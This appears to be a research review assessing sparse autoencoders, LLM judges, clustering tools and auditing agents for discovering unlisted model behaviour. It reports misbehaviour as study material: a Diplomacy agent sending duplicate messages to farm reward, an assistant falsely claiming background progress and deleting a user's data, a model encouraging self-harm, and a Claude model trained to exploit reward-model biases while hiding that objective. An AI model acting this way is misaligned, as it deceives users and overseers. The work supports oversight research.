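SAEs have done badly in several tests of their usefulness. Peng and colleagues argue that those tests used SAEs for the wrong kind of task, one where someone has already chosen the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model less sycophantic. They accept that SAEs may be weak at such tasks, but think SAEs are especially useful for finding concepts that nobody chose in advance, such as those that make people click on a headline.

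A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the original activations. A probe trained directly on the activations can also use the information the SAE lost. But a probe needs a target, so it can't list concepts that nobody has named.

A concept can be "unknown" here even if researchers are familiar with it. They may understand surprise, for example, but not know that it predicts clicks. Much unlisted behaviour is like this, including the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

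The best-known negative result comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, and simulated a developer who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the developer's options, these won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. SAEs didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either, and SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test data differed from the training data.

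Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were close to perfect on both familiar data and the new jailbreaks, while probes built on a few SAE features did nearly perfectly on familiar data but worse on the jailbreaks. The team had expected the SAE probes to work best on new jailbreaks, because they should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

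The team decided to put less work into SAEs and suggested the field had somewhat over-invested in them. They based this on several negative results and known defects, such as features that fail to fire when they should. They did not call SAEs useless, since one had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the team's post, distinguished three hopes for SAEs: finding "unknown unknowns", representing concepts crisply, and breaking activations down completely into concepts. He said the team had tested the last two, and the first remained promising, though it was a weaker claim. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that probing didn't test those two hopes either, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. Nanda's side answered that if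 SAE probes do much worse than ordinary probes, that still suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

Marks also puts less weight on discovery than Peng and colleagues do. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters, such as whether the model gives the answer it believes or the one it thinks a person will accept.

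Peng and colleagues' distinction explains most of the negative results, but not all. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for accidental patterns and labelling errors in datasets, which is closer to discovery. The SAE found some, but so did simpler methods. One of Nanda's co-authors doubted that SAEs are better at generating hypotheses than methods that need only a model's text. The case for SAEs in discovery is strongest where they found more than a language model in a direct comparison, as with the planted correlations.

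### Missed features

Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features do less damage in discovery than in detection, because a developer can check each suggestion. Once an SAE has been used to find a type of headline that may get more clicks, people or a language model can label the headlines directly, without the SAE.

This check removes false suggestions but can't add ones the SAE missed. Suppose the share of answers that flatter the user rises by 10 percentage points in a new model, but the SAE's flattery feature fires on only a fifth of flattering answers. The measured difference is then 2 points, below the 3-point threshold, so flattery never reaches the judge.

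Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are particularly likely to miss rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could count how many an SAE recovered. The most common features appeared in about 1 example in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

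The usual measure of quality did not reveal the problem. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. An SAE can reach that score by learning only frequent features, because rare ones contribute little to the total error. Real activations may have a different structure from these artificial ones, but the training loss itself favours common features.

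Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping one part of each SAE at or close to random values. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones. For example, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90, on a test of how well the labels describe the features. High scores therefore don't show that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

That matters less for comparing texts than for explaining a model. A feature's frequency is useful as long as the feature fires on the right texts and has an accurate label. In two of the three partly random designs, the SAE could still learn which texts should make a feature fire. In the third, random weights fixed what each feature responded to, and training adjusted only the firing threshold and the reconstruction. All three would make good baselines for dataset comparison. If they found the same differences as a fully trained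 SAE, developers could perhaps use an SAE that takes less compute to train.

Choosing a good SAE is difficult too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests. At some settings, two of the tests gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish four similar SAEs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which had not revealed a problem in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The most reliable of the other tests uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, which all concern known concepts. A developer looking for unlisted behaviour would probably learn more by planting some in a set of transcripts and checking whether the SAE finds it.

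### The dictionary is also a list

An SAE's dictionary is thousands of times longer than a rubric, and nobody has to write it, but it is still a fixed list. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find gaps only for concepts the SAE represents.

The concepts an SAE learns depend on its training data. Goodfire trained its SAE on chat conversations, and the SAE worked best for searching similar text. Google DeepMind's SAEs detected harmful requests better after extra training on chat data, but still not as well as ordinary probes. An SAE trained on chat might have no feature for switching off error logging, or only a broad one for editing configuration files.

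People can also remove features from an SAE. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE had no label available, and the researchers suggest this is likely because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". Removing harmful features may make an SAE safer to publish, but it also makes the SAE less useful for oversight, because those features could reveal dangerous behaviour.

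Feature labels can also be misleading. One feature that rose when a model rewrote its answers in an organised tone was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content". The researchers therefore wrote new labels for the top features and told the summarising model to ignore any label that didn't fit the examples. Even so, they describe what is probably a single habit of the model LLaVA-Next in two ways, as nonsensical phrases with words like "nobody" and as appeals to common knowledge. A developer who read only the second description would look for the wrong fault.

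Long transcripts are another problem. Goodfire's service accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so a 50,000-token transcript would have to be split into 25 pieces. The reader would then process an agent's command without the earlier message that prohibited it. Keeping only each feature's highest value across the pieces would also make the comparison less sensitive, because many features will fire somewhere in such a long text.

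The last step relies on an LLM judge again, so it is prone to the usual errors. The judge can work well when the claim is easy to check. Kempf and colleagues' judge found a difference in table use in 11.4% of pairs of answers, close to the 13.2-point rise they measured with a text search. But a judge can also reject a true finding if it fails to identify why the behaviour matters. If an SAE showed that one agent read the version history far more often than others, a judge could confirm the frequency, but that wouldn't establish whether the agent was cheating.

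## A test on reinforcement learning runs in the game Diplomacy

Most of the SAE comparisons so far used short chat answers from finished models. Yan and colleagues applied an SAE to much longer transcripts from a model still in training, and compared the results with LLM summaries of the same transcripts. The goal with both methods was to find how the model's behaviour changed during training, without a list of changes to look for.

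### The game and the two runs

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for territories called supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. Players negotiate in private messages, which don't bind anyone, and then all reveal their moves at once.

The model in training played France against six copies of Grok 4 Fast, which were not being trained. It used tools to send messages, give orders, end a phase of the game and keep a diary. Yan and colleagues studied two training runs of 25 batches each. The model kept improving in one, while its reward levelled off in the other.

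Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* is a model card for what appears to be the successful run, which started from Qwen3-235B. France earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and, in every phase, 0.2 points for each centre it held beyond its original three. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during a movement phase. Baskerville's *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026), a post by the researchers about the study, gives the message reward as 0.2, but the paper and the model card both give 0.02.

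| Training update | Average reward | Supply centres | Turns per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 |

The reward more than tripled, but France gained less than one extra centre. Each game lasted ten phases, so if France rarely lost a centre after taking it, territory can account for at most 1.87 + (10 × 0.2 × 1.87), or about 5.6 of the final 7.0 points. The other 1.4 points must then have come from at least 70 messages per game. Good Start Labs did not test the model on separate games, so the table shows only training results.

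### Two ways of reading the transcripts

Both methods used the same 1,800 of the 6,400 transcripts in the paper. The researchers mention only the 1,800 in their post.

Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each transcript and then each batch, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the summaries. The instructions for each transcript were to write a timeline that quoted every message and diary entry exactly. For each batch, they were to identify shared strategies, common mistakes and new behaviours.

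The final prompt included sample hypotheses, and Claude may have copied from them. One sample described a defiant tone with the words "issuing ultimatums and rejecting demands", and the same five words appear in a hypothesis that Claude returned. The researchers may have based the sample on an earlier result, but it was still in the prompt when Claude wrote the hypothesis.

The SAE method had five steps:

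1. Gemma 3 27B read each transcript, and an SAE with about 262,000 features converted its activations. The program kept the 250 strongest features for each token.
2. The program discarded all tokens that the agent had not written, such as tool results.
3. It combined each feature's values over a transcript, for instance by adding them up, and calculated how closely the result followed the batch number. One measure was Spearman correlation, which is 1 if a feature always rises from one batch to the next and −1 if it always falls.
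4. A language model labelled the features with the strongest correlations and rated how interesting they were from 1 to 5. The researchers usually dropped those below 3.
5. A language model grouped related features into meta-features and wrote a hypothesis for each group. The researchers call this step Meta-Autointerp.

One meta-feature combined four features related to Napoleon and became stronger during training. The features for "empire" and "royal titles" both rose sharply at step 13. Grouping features helps people recognise a habit, since a single feature may respond to only one word.

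Differences in length can distort these results, as with the chat answers. Games in the model card's run nearly doubled in length, which alone would raise many totals, and about 60% of the features rose with the batch number. For some features, including the Napoleon references, Yan and colleagues also counted related keywords and adjusted for length. These counts closely followed the SAE values, so length is unlikely to explain those rises.

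### Judges, experts and volunteers disagree

Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses in three ways. In the largest test, three LLM judges read pairs of 250-token excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and guessed which came later. Each judge saw 50 pairs per hypothesis, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. A hypothesis passed if it made their guesses significantly more accurate.

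Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They scored each hypothesis 1 or 0 on whether it helped them understand the training, and 1 or 0 on whether its meaning was clear.

Finally, 32 volunteers did the same guessing task as the LLM judges, giving 277 answers on 18 hypotheses. The researchers' post lists 25 participants, but each person could answer at most ten questions, so 277 answers would need at least 28 people.

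| Source of hypotheses | Passed with LLM judges | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Average change in volunteers' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 | 0.86 | −16.5 points |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 | 0.72 | Not tested |
| SAE meta-features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 | 0.83 | +9 points |

The experts slightly preferred the summaries' hypotheses, although those did worst with the LLM judges. The summaries' lead over the meta-features is too small to mean much, given only 42 ratings for the summaries and 60 for the meta-features. Single features clearly did worse. This may be partly because the researchers removed low-rated features before forming the meta-features, but drew the single features at random from the 200 with the strongest correlations.

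With the LLM judges, hypotheses from summaries raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on average and those from single features by 8.0, a smaller gap than the one in pass rates.

Some of the published statistics are also hard to reconcile. One hypothesis has a 20-point gain in accuracy and a p value of 0.749, which normally means the gain could easily be chance. But a 20-point gain over 150 answers means that, with the hint, at least 30 more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Even if all 150 answers changed, 90 to right and 60 to wrong, the p value would be about 0.02. Either the result comes from far fewer answers, or one of the two figures is wrong.

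The volunteers' average accuracy was about 48% both with and without a hypothesis. Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses made people more accurate, compared with one of the six from summaries:

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More possessive language about territory | SAE | 100% |
| More focus on opposing Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| More imperial role-play | SAE | 83% |
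| More formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | 33% |
| More diplomatic deception | Summaries | 25% |
| More diplomacy in foreign languages | SAE | 20% |
| Less trouble with the tool for giving orders | Summaries | 0% |

Each hypothesis received only about eight answers, so its accuracy has a standard error of nearly 18 percentage points. The accuracies vary more than guessing alone would explain, but each hypothesis came with only five pairs of excerpts, and some pairs may have been harder than others. The volunteers saw the same pairs without a hypothesis, which would have allowed a correction for difficulty, but the published changes in accuracy all use one overall baseline of 48%.

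All three hypotheses about a behaviour becoming rarer had an accuracy of 25% or less. Volunteers may have applied the hint backwards and chosen the excerpt that contained the behaviour. If so, clearer wording could have helped more than better hypotheses.

### Excerpts of 250 tokens

An excerpt of 250 tokens is about half a percent of a transcript. That is easily enough to show a royal title, but it can hardly show that France became less likely to collapse in the first few years of the game, which was one of the summaries' hypotheses. To recognise deception, a reader would often need to see both a peace offer and the attack that followed.

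SAE features are better suited to short excerpts because they respond to individual tokens. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of context probably hurt the hypotheses from summaries more than those from SAE features. When Kempf and colleagues compared pairs of models, their judge read complete chat answers, and hypotheses written by a language model usually passed more often than those from an SAE, the opposite of the Diplomacy result. Excerpt length is a plausible reason for the difference, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

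How the researchers chose excerpts could also make a false hypothesis look true. In the main test, they chose one excerpt because it strongly showed the behaviour and drew the other at random. Even if royal titles were equally common throughout training, a judge told that they increase would usually guess correctly if the late excerpt always contained a title and the early one usually didn't.

Yan and colleagues checked for this by drawing each of the two excerpts at random from its stage of training. The average gain from single features fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 points, and the gain from summaries stayed at 8.3. So the choice of excerpts doesn't seem to explain much of those average gains. But the published check doesn't cover meta-features, so the choice of excerpts could still explain part of their 90% pass rate.

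The three judges rarely agreed without a hypothesis, but with one they all gave the same answer on 71% of pairs, and 97% of those answers were right. This is good evidence that the hypotheses gave them something specific to look for. However, the tests used the same training runs as the hypotheses, so they don't show whether another Diplomacy run would change in the same ways.

### Duplicate messages and diary entries

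The summaries mostly described broad changes, such as forming alliances against Germany and making fewer mistakes with tools. The SAE found more specific habits, including imperial role-play, foreign languages, garbled text and the agent correcting its own reasoning. Both methods found ultimatums and a fall in tool errors.

One SAE feature responded when the agent sent duplicate messages, an easy way to earn reward because each message in a movement phase earned 0.02 points even if it repeated an earlier one. While investigating this by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A second SAE feature tracked these entries, and its values correlated closely with those of the first. Text searches confirmed both behaviours.

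A developer who read the reward formula might well have thought to check for duplicate messages. Duplicate diary entries are a better example of unlisted behaviour, because nothing in the formula suggests them. The SAE alone didn't reveal the connection between the two, and a person had to follow up on one feature before noticing the other habit.

In a revised abstract for the ICLR conference, Yan and colleagues describe the duplicate diary entries as rewarded behaviour spreading to similar actions that earned no reward. That may be right, but training could also have made the model more repetitive in general. Training again without the message reward would test this. If the duplicate entries still appeared, that reward would not be the cause.

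### An early warning seen in hindsight

Before batch 9, the successful and failed runs had similar rewards. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 20 SAE features to tell which run a transcript came from. Its AUC reached 0.8 around batch 6 and was close to 1 after batch 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, which responded when the agent correctly used the tool for ending a phase. The successful model learned to do this from batch 6, but the failed one didn't.

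This would help a developer work out why the second run had failed. It is weaker evidence that a classifier could give early warning of failure, because the researchers trained this one on transcripts labelled by run and already knew how both runs had ended. Someone watching a new run at batch 6 would have no such labels. A classifier could also separate the two runs using any consistent difference between them, even one unrelated to failure. Researchers would need many runs of each kind to learn which differences predict failure.

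Yan and colleagues compared the SAE's warning only with the reward curve, but developers usually log other numbers too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises watching the variety of the model's output, the spread of rewards and the share of tool calls that the program can't parse. According to the guide, most failed runs show trouble in these numbers 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. That range can't apply directly to runs of only 25 steps, but a simple count of successful calls to the phase-ending tool might have given the same warning as the SAE feature.

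A larger experiment in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), covering 100 failed and 200 healthy training runs, shows why that comparison matters. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of the chance of failure to a predictor based on logged numbers raised its AUC by 0.013, and adding Claude Opus 5's estimate raised it by 0.018. Neither gain was clearly different from zero. SAE features might do better than these estimates, but they would also have to improve a predictor that already uses the logged numbers.

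### Giving the behaviours to an untrained model

The researchers also tested whether their findings could improve an untrained model's play. They added ten behaviours to its system prompt, each with three examples from the training transcripts. Its average game score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of about 14%.

The paper describes ten games with the additional prompt and ten without it, but the reported statistics fit twice as many. The standard deviations were 8.06 with the prompt and 2.24 without it. For n games in each condition, the test statistic is

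t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / n)

With n = 10, t is about 2.06 and the p value is slightly above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. With n = 20, t is 2.91 and the p value is about 0.006, as the paper reports. Either the researchers ran 40 games in total, or the evidence is much weaker than they report.

Even if the gain is real, it's unclear which part of the prompt caused it. Yan and colleagues say all ten behaviours came from SAE meta-features, but the last two, opposing Germany and taking calculated risks, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. Some examples also fit their headings poorly, such as "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict" under "Calculated Risk-Taking."

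The untrained model might have improved after reading any 30 passages from the training transcripts. A fairer comparison would have given the other group a prompt of the same length with randomly chosen passages. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the behaviours one at a time.

### Which objections the study tests

The Diplomacy experiment is mainly relevant to one of the three objections to LLM judges and summaries, that they miss behaviour nobody listed. The SAE found habits that the summaries did not report, but it missed broad strategies that the summaries found. However, the summariser had open-ended instructions to look for new behaviours, so the experiment didn't test a judge that scores only against a fixed rubric.

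*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used an LLM judge to label tactics such as compliments and reassurance in messages from the same game. Yan and colleagues could have applied a similar list of tactics to their two runs and counted how many of the SAE's findings it missed.

The paper asserts that judges and summaries are expensive, but doesn't compare their cost with that of the SAE method, which also requires a language model to read every transcript and others to label and group the features. Using a smaller model as the reader might make the SAE method cheaper, since SAEs on readers as small as 4 billion parameters contributed useful hypotheses at similar rates.

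The researchers also didn't measure hallucination. They asked the summarising models for exact quotations but don't report how many were genuine. The 11 summary hypotheses that failed with the LLM judges aren't necessarily hallucinations, because a true claim about a whole game can fail when the judge sees only two excerpts. The main results also depend on LLM judges, whose reliability the researchers question in their post.

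Baskerville, the product behind the SAE analysis, has a waitlist for customers, so some of those involved may have a commercial interest in the method. The researchers still acknowledged its weaknesses, writing in the abstract that even SAE features that look helpful "may be worse than useless to humans".

### Later studies of training runs

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Diplomacy study. Some later researchers have used SAEs to study other kinds of training, with stronger tests of cause and effect.

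Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it learned to solve maths problems. They trained one SAE on the model's activations from before and during its reinforcement learning, instead of having another model read its text. Each feature therefore kept the same meaning throughout, so they could measure its change by subtracting its average value at the start from its average at the end.

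Only about ten features changed substantially. Most of those that grew stronger related to formatting, such as breaks between steps and the edges of mathematical notation. To test whether these features mattered, the researchers added them to the untrained model's activations.

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Used the required format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 5.0% | 9.2% |
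| Untrained, with the features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| Trained | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Much of the early improvement came from formatting answers so the grading program could read them. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, accuracy changed much less at first, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. A developer who saw only the original score could have mistaken better formatting for better mathematics. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with the batch number, but the method requires access to the model's activations during training, and the experiment didn't involve long games or tool use.

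SAEs can also help developers inspect training data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) trained an SAE with only 32 features on representations of a model's training responses, then had GPT-5 describe each feature from the 15 responses that activated it most. A person can easily read all 32 descriptions, but so few features are likely to miss rare habits.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) predicts, before training begins, what a model will learn from a dataset. The researchers group SAE features that tend to be active together, use the groups to propose habits the dataset will teach, and then train a model to check those proposals. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports that the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. That would let a developer remove the data behind a bad habit before training.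 In Diplomacy, though, the model generates its own transcripts as it learns, so most of the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

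## Judges and auditors that search without a checklist

The third objection to LLM judges is that they detect only features someone already knows to look for. The best reply is that a capable judge doesn't need a list. A frontier model's training data describes many ways software and advice can go wrong, so it can often recognise a fault that no rubric names. It still needs guidance on where to look, because an open instruction to flag anything else that looks wrong tends to produce many false alarms.

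### Starting from the user's mood

A judge can start with conversations in which the user gets upset. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI describes a search with four steps:

1. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow this, and picks out those in which the user's mood worsens.
2. It considers whether the assistant did anything wrong that might have caused the decline.
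3. It explains what went wrong and quotes the passages that show it.
4. Language models group the diagnoses and summarise the common themes.

In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. Without asking, the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows and made no backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. In another conversation, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and deliver by a certain time, which it had no way of doing. After the user had waited for hours, it contradicted its progress reports and admitted that it couldn't do the work.

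The user's complaint showed the judge what the user had meant. A judge that saw only the macro could reasonably have passed it, much as Claude Opus 4.6 passed the `git log` command.

Sheahan found that conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's Model Spec. Mood is therefore a useful signal, but a search limited to these conversations could miss most violations. If 10% of 100,000 conversations show a decline, and 2% of those break the Spec compared with 1% of the rest, the search would cover 200 violations and miss 900. Conversation length may explain part of the link, since a longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to make a mistake and the user more time to lose patience.

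As a check, OpenAI compared the diagnoses for three of its models. The judges found that GPT-5's faults more often involved tone than GPT-4o's did, and that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. They also found GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions, keeping a conversation flowing and being honest. These findings matched what users and OpenAI's own tests had already reported. The judges can therefore pick up real differences without a list, but the check doesn't show that they can find a difference nobody knew about.

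OpenAI also tested whether stronger judges do better. The test set combined real conversations with attempts by people to provoke bad behaviour. Judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and GPT-5's ratings were closer to those of human experts than o3's, which were closer than o1's. The three models came in the same order on F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It depends on how common the problems are, and OpenAI made them more common in the test set than in real use. A judge with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate has an F1 of 0.86 if half the conversations contain problems, but only 0.24 if 1% do. The judges' ranking is therefore more informative than their scores, but it may be less informative on real traffic, because the better judges' higher F1 came from improved recall, and the false alarm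 rate matters more when problems are rare.

### Faults that upset nobody

This search depends on a user noticing something and replying. A person who gets a wrong answer and closes the window leaves no record of their mood, and an agent working alone may have no user to react. If a coding agent switches off error logging, the developer might not find out until weeks later, in a different conversation.

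A search for worsening user moods can also miss faults that users enjoy. Many people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so such a search would probably have missed most of its flattery, though it might have caught conversations in which the model fuelled a user's anger.

The person harmed may not be in the conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the search found it only because the user's draft contained expressions of distress, which the model took for the user's own feelings.

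Many of the behaviours found also broke rules that OpenAI had already written down. Of the seven examples in the post, four clearly broke the Model Spec, one was a minor violation and one was borderline. The seventh concerned OpenAI's usage policy. A judge that used the Spec as its rubric might have found most of them.

But it might not have found them easily. The Spec tells the model to state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, but doesn't mention macros that delete rows. The user's complaint makes the connection much easier to see. Sheahan doesn't compare the search with a judge that applies the Spec to the same conversations. That comparison would be the most direct test of the third objection.

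OpenAI was also evaluating its own models with its own judges, on conversations that outsiders can't read. The post gives no error rate for the diagnoses on ordinary traffic, so it's unclear how many a person would confirm.

### Grouping conversations from the bottom up

Some harm is visible only across many conversations, and nobody gets upset in any of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to find such patterns. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as which task the user wanted done. The tool converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The tool then arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, under a few dozen broad headings for an analyst to browse.

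Nobody has to choose the groups in advance. One large group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Clio can also reveal another monitor's errors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful and missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison would have missed any error that Claude shared with the classifiers.

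Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

That test measured common topics, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, Clio normally deletes groups below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from tools like this, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear only 10 times in a run of 100,000, so with that cut-off Clio would delete the group even if it had correctly grouped those conversations. Anthropic drops the cut-off in safety investigations, but the clustering may still scatter the 10 conversations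 among larger groups.

The question Clio starts with also limits what it can find. To find faults in the assistant, a developer would have to ask about the assistant's conduct instead of the user's task. The safety cases Tamkin and colleagues report mostly concern misuse by people, not faults in Claude.

### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads individual accounts more closely. Anthropic built it when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. One click on a website might be part of an ordinary software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a judge that sees only one interaction can't tell which.

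A model therefore condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries in a single prompt and describes what the account is doing overall and how harmful it might be. This model has a list of harms to look for and an instruction to flag clearly harmful use that isn't on the list. The monitor went beyond its list when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though these are far easier to recognise as harmful than reading a version history.

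Anthropic's staff also compared summaries with the original interactions, a check that the Diplomacy study didn't report. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Even at that accuracy, an overall description based on 300 summaries would draw on about 12 inaccurate ones, which could introduce errors. The model cites the interactions behind its claims, and reviewers read those and a random sample of others before acting, so they can catch some of these errors.

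### Docent and investigator agents

Transluce, a research organisation, applies similar methods to agents. Its tool Docent summarises, groups and searches transcripts, and Transluce says it also finds interesting observations when the user has no specific question. A developer can ask for the main reasons an agent fails. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the tool then splits the failures into ever narrower groups until each is specific enough to act on, and its report cites the runs behind every claim.

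3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* gives an example from Transluce's work. The coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench. Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. A code-quality rubric would not have revealed this, though a simple count of time-outs would have.

Docent can also start from a behaviour that the developer can name. It turns a vague idea such as "sycophancy" or "cheating" into a detailed rubric that a judge can apply to every transcript, though this has the usual limits of rubrics.

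Transluce's investigator agents also need a stated behaviour. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) explains that the researchers give the agent a rubric for the behaviour and use reinforcement learning to train the agent to find situations that produce that behaviour. In one test, the agent wrote a message as an anxious, depressed user, and a Qwen model responded by encouraging self-harm.

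Few people would have thought of the message's exact wording, so finding it was a discovery, but the researchers had already decided to look for encouragement of self-harm. This kind of investigator can show a developer when a known fault occurs. A tool that explores transcripts can suggest faults the developer hadn't considered, but only those that already appear in the transcripts it reads.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

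Researchers can test open-ended search by planting a fault and asking people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained it on invented documents about reward models, which score answers during training in place of people. The documents described 52 false preferences of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these preferences and not to reveal why.

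The model also began to exploit the other five, which the second stage of training had not rewarded. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly, not just 47 habits.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to explain the objective and identify more than 90% of the false preferences.

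| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for the false preferences | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Odd answers in chat, then SAE features | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

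Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Team 3 used an opening in which the model seemed to be reminding itself what not to mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team words to search for in the training data.

Access to the training data probably mattered more than the choice of tool. All three successful teams found the invented documents, although these made up only 1 in 10,000 of the text sequences they received. Team 4, which lacked that access, identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours despite working more than twice as long as any other team. Access wasn't the only difference, since Team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic.

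The game is weaker evidence for SAEs than Team 1's 90-minute result suggests. That team's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to search the training data with a small embedding model, and one of the invented documents was the 20th closest match. SAEs had an advantage when the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, because the embedding search usually failed with such examples. Clio-style clustering of the training data didn't reveal the documents on its own.

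A real fault would probably be harder to trace, because the teams knew they were looking for a bad habit, and developers rarely have documents that spell one out. But this test was harder in one respect. The researchers had trained the model to hide its objective, whereas nobody is trying to conceal most unlisted behaviour.

### Automated auditors

A language model can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer, as a person would, so researchers can measure its success rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that could chat with the audited model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the same game in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may overstate how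 well the agent would do on a new problem, because Anthropic had also used the game while developing it.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It collected many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read. A third agent succeeded in 88% of its runs, but its task was easier because researchers told it which behaviour to look for. It had to build a test that distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it.

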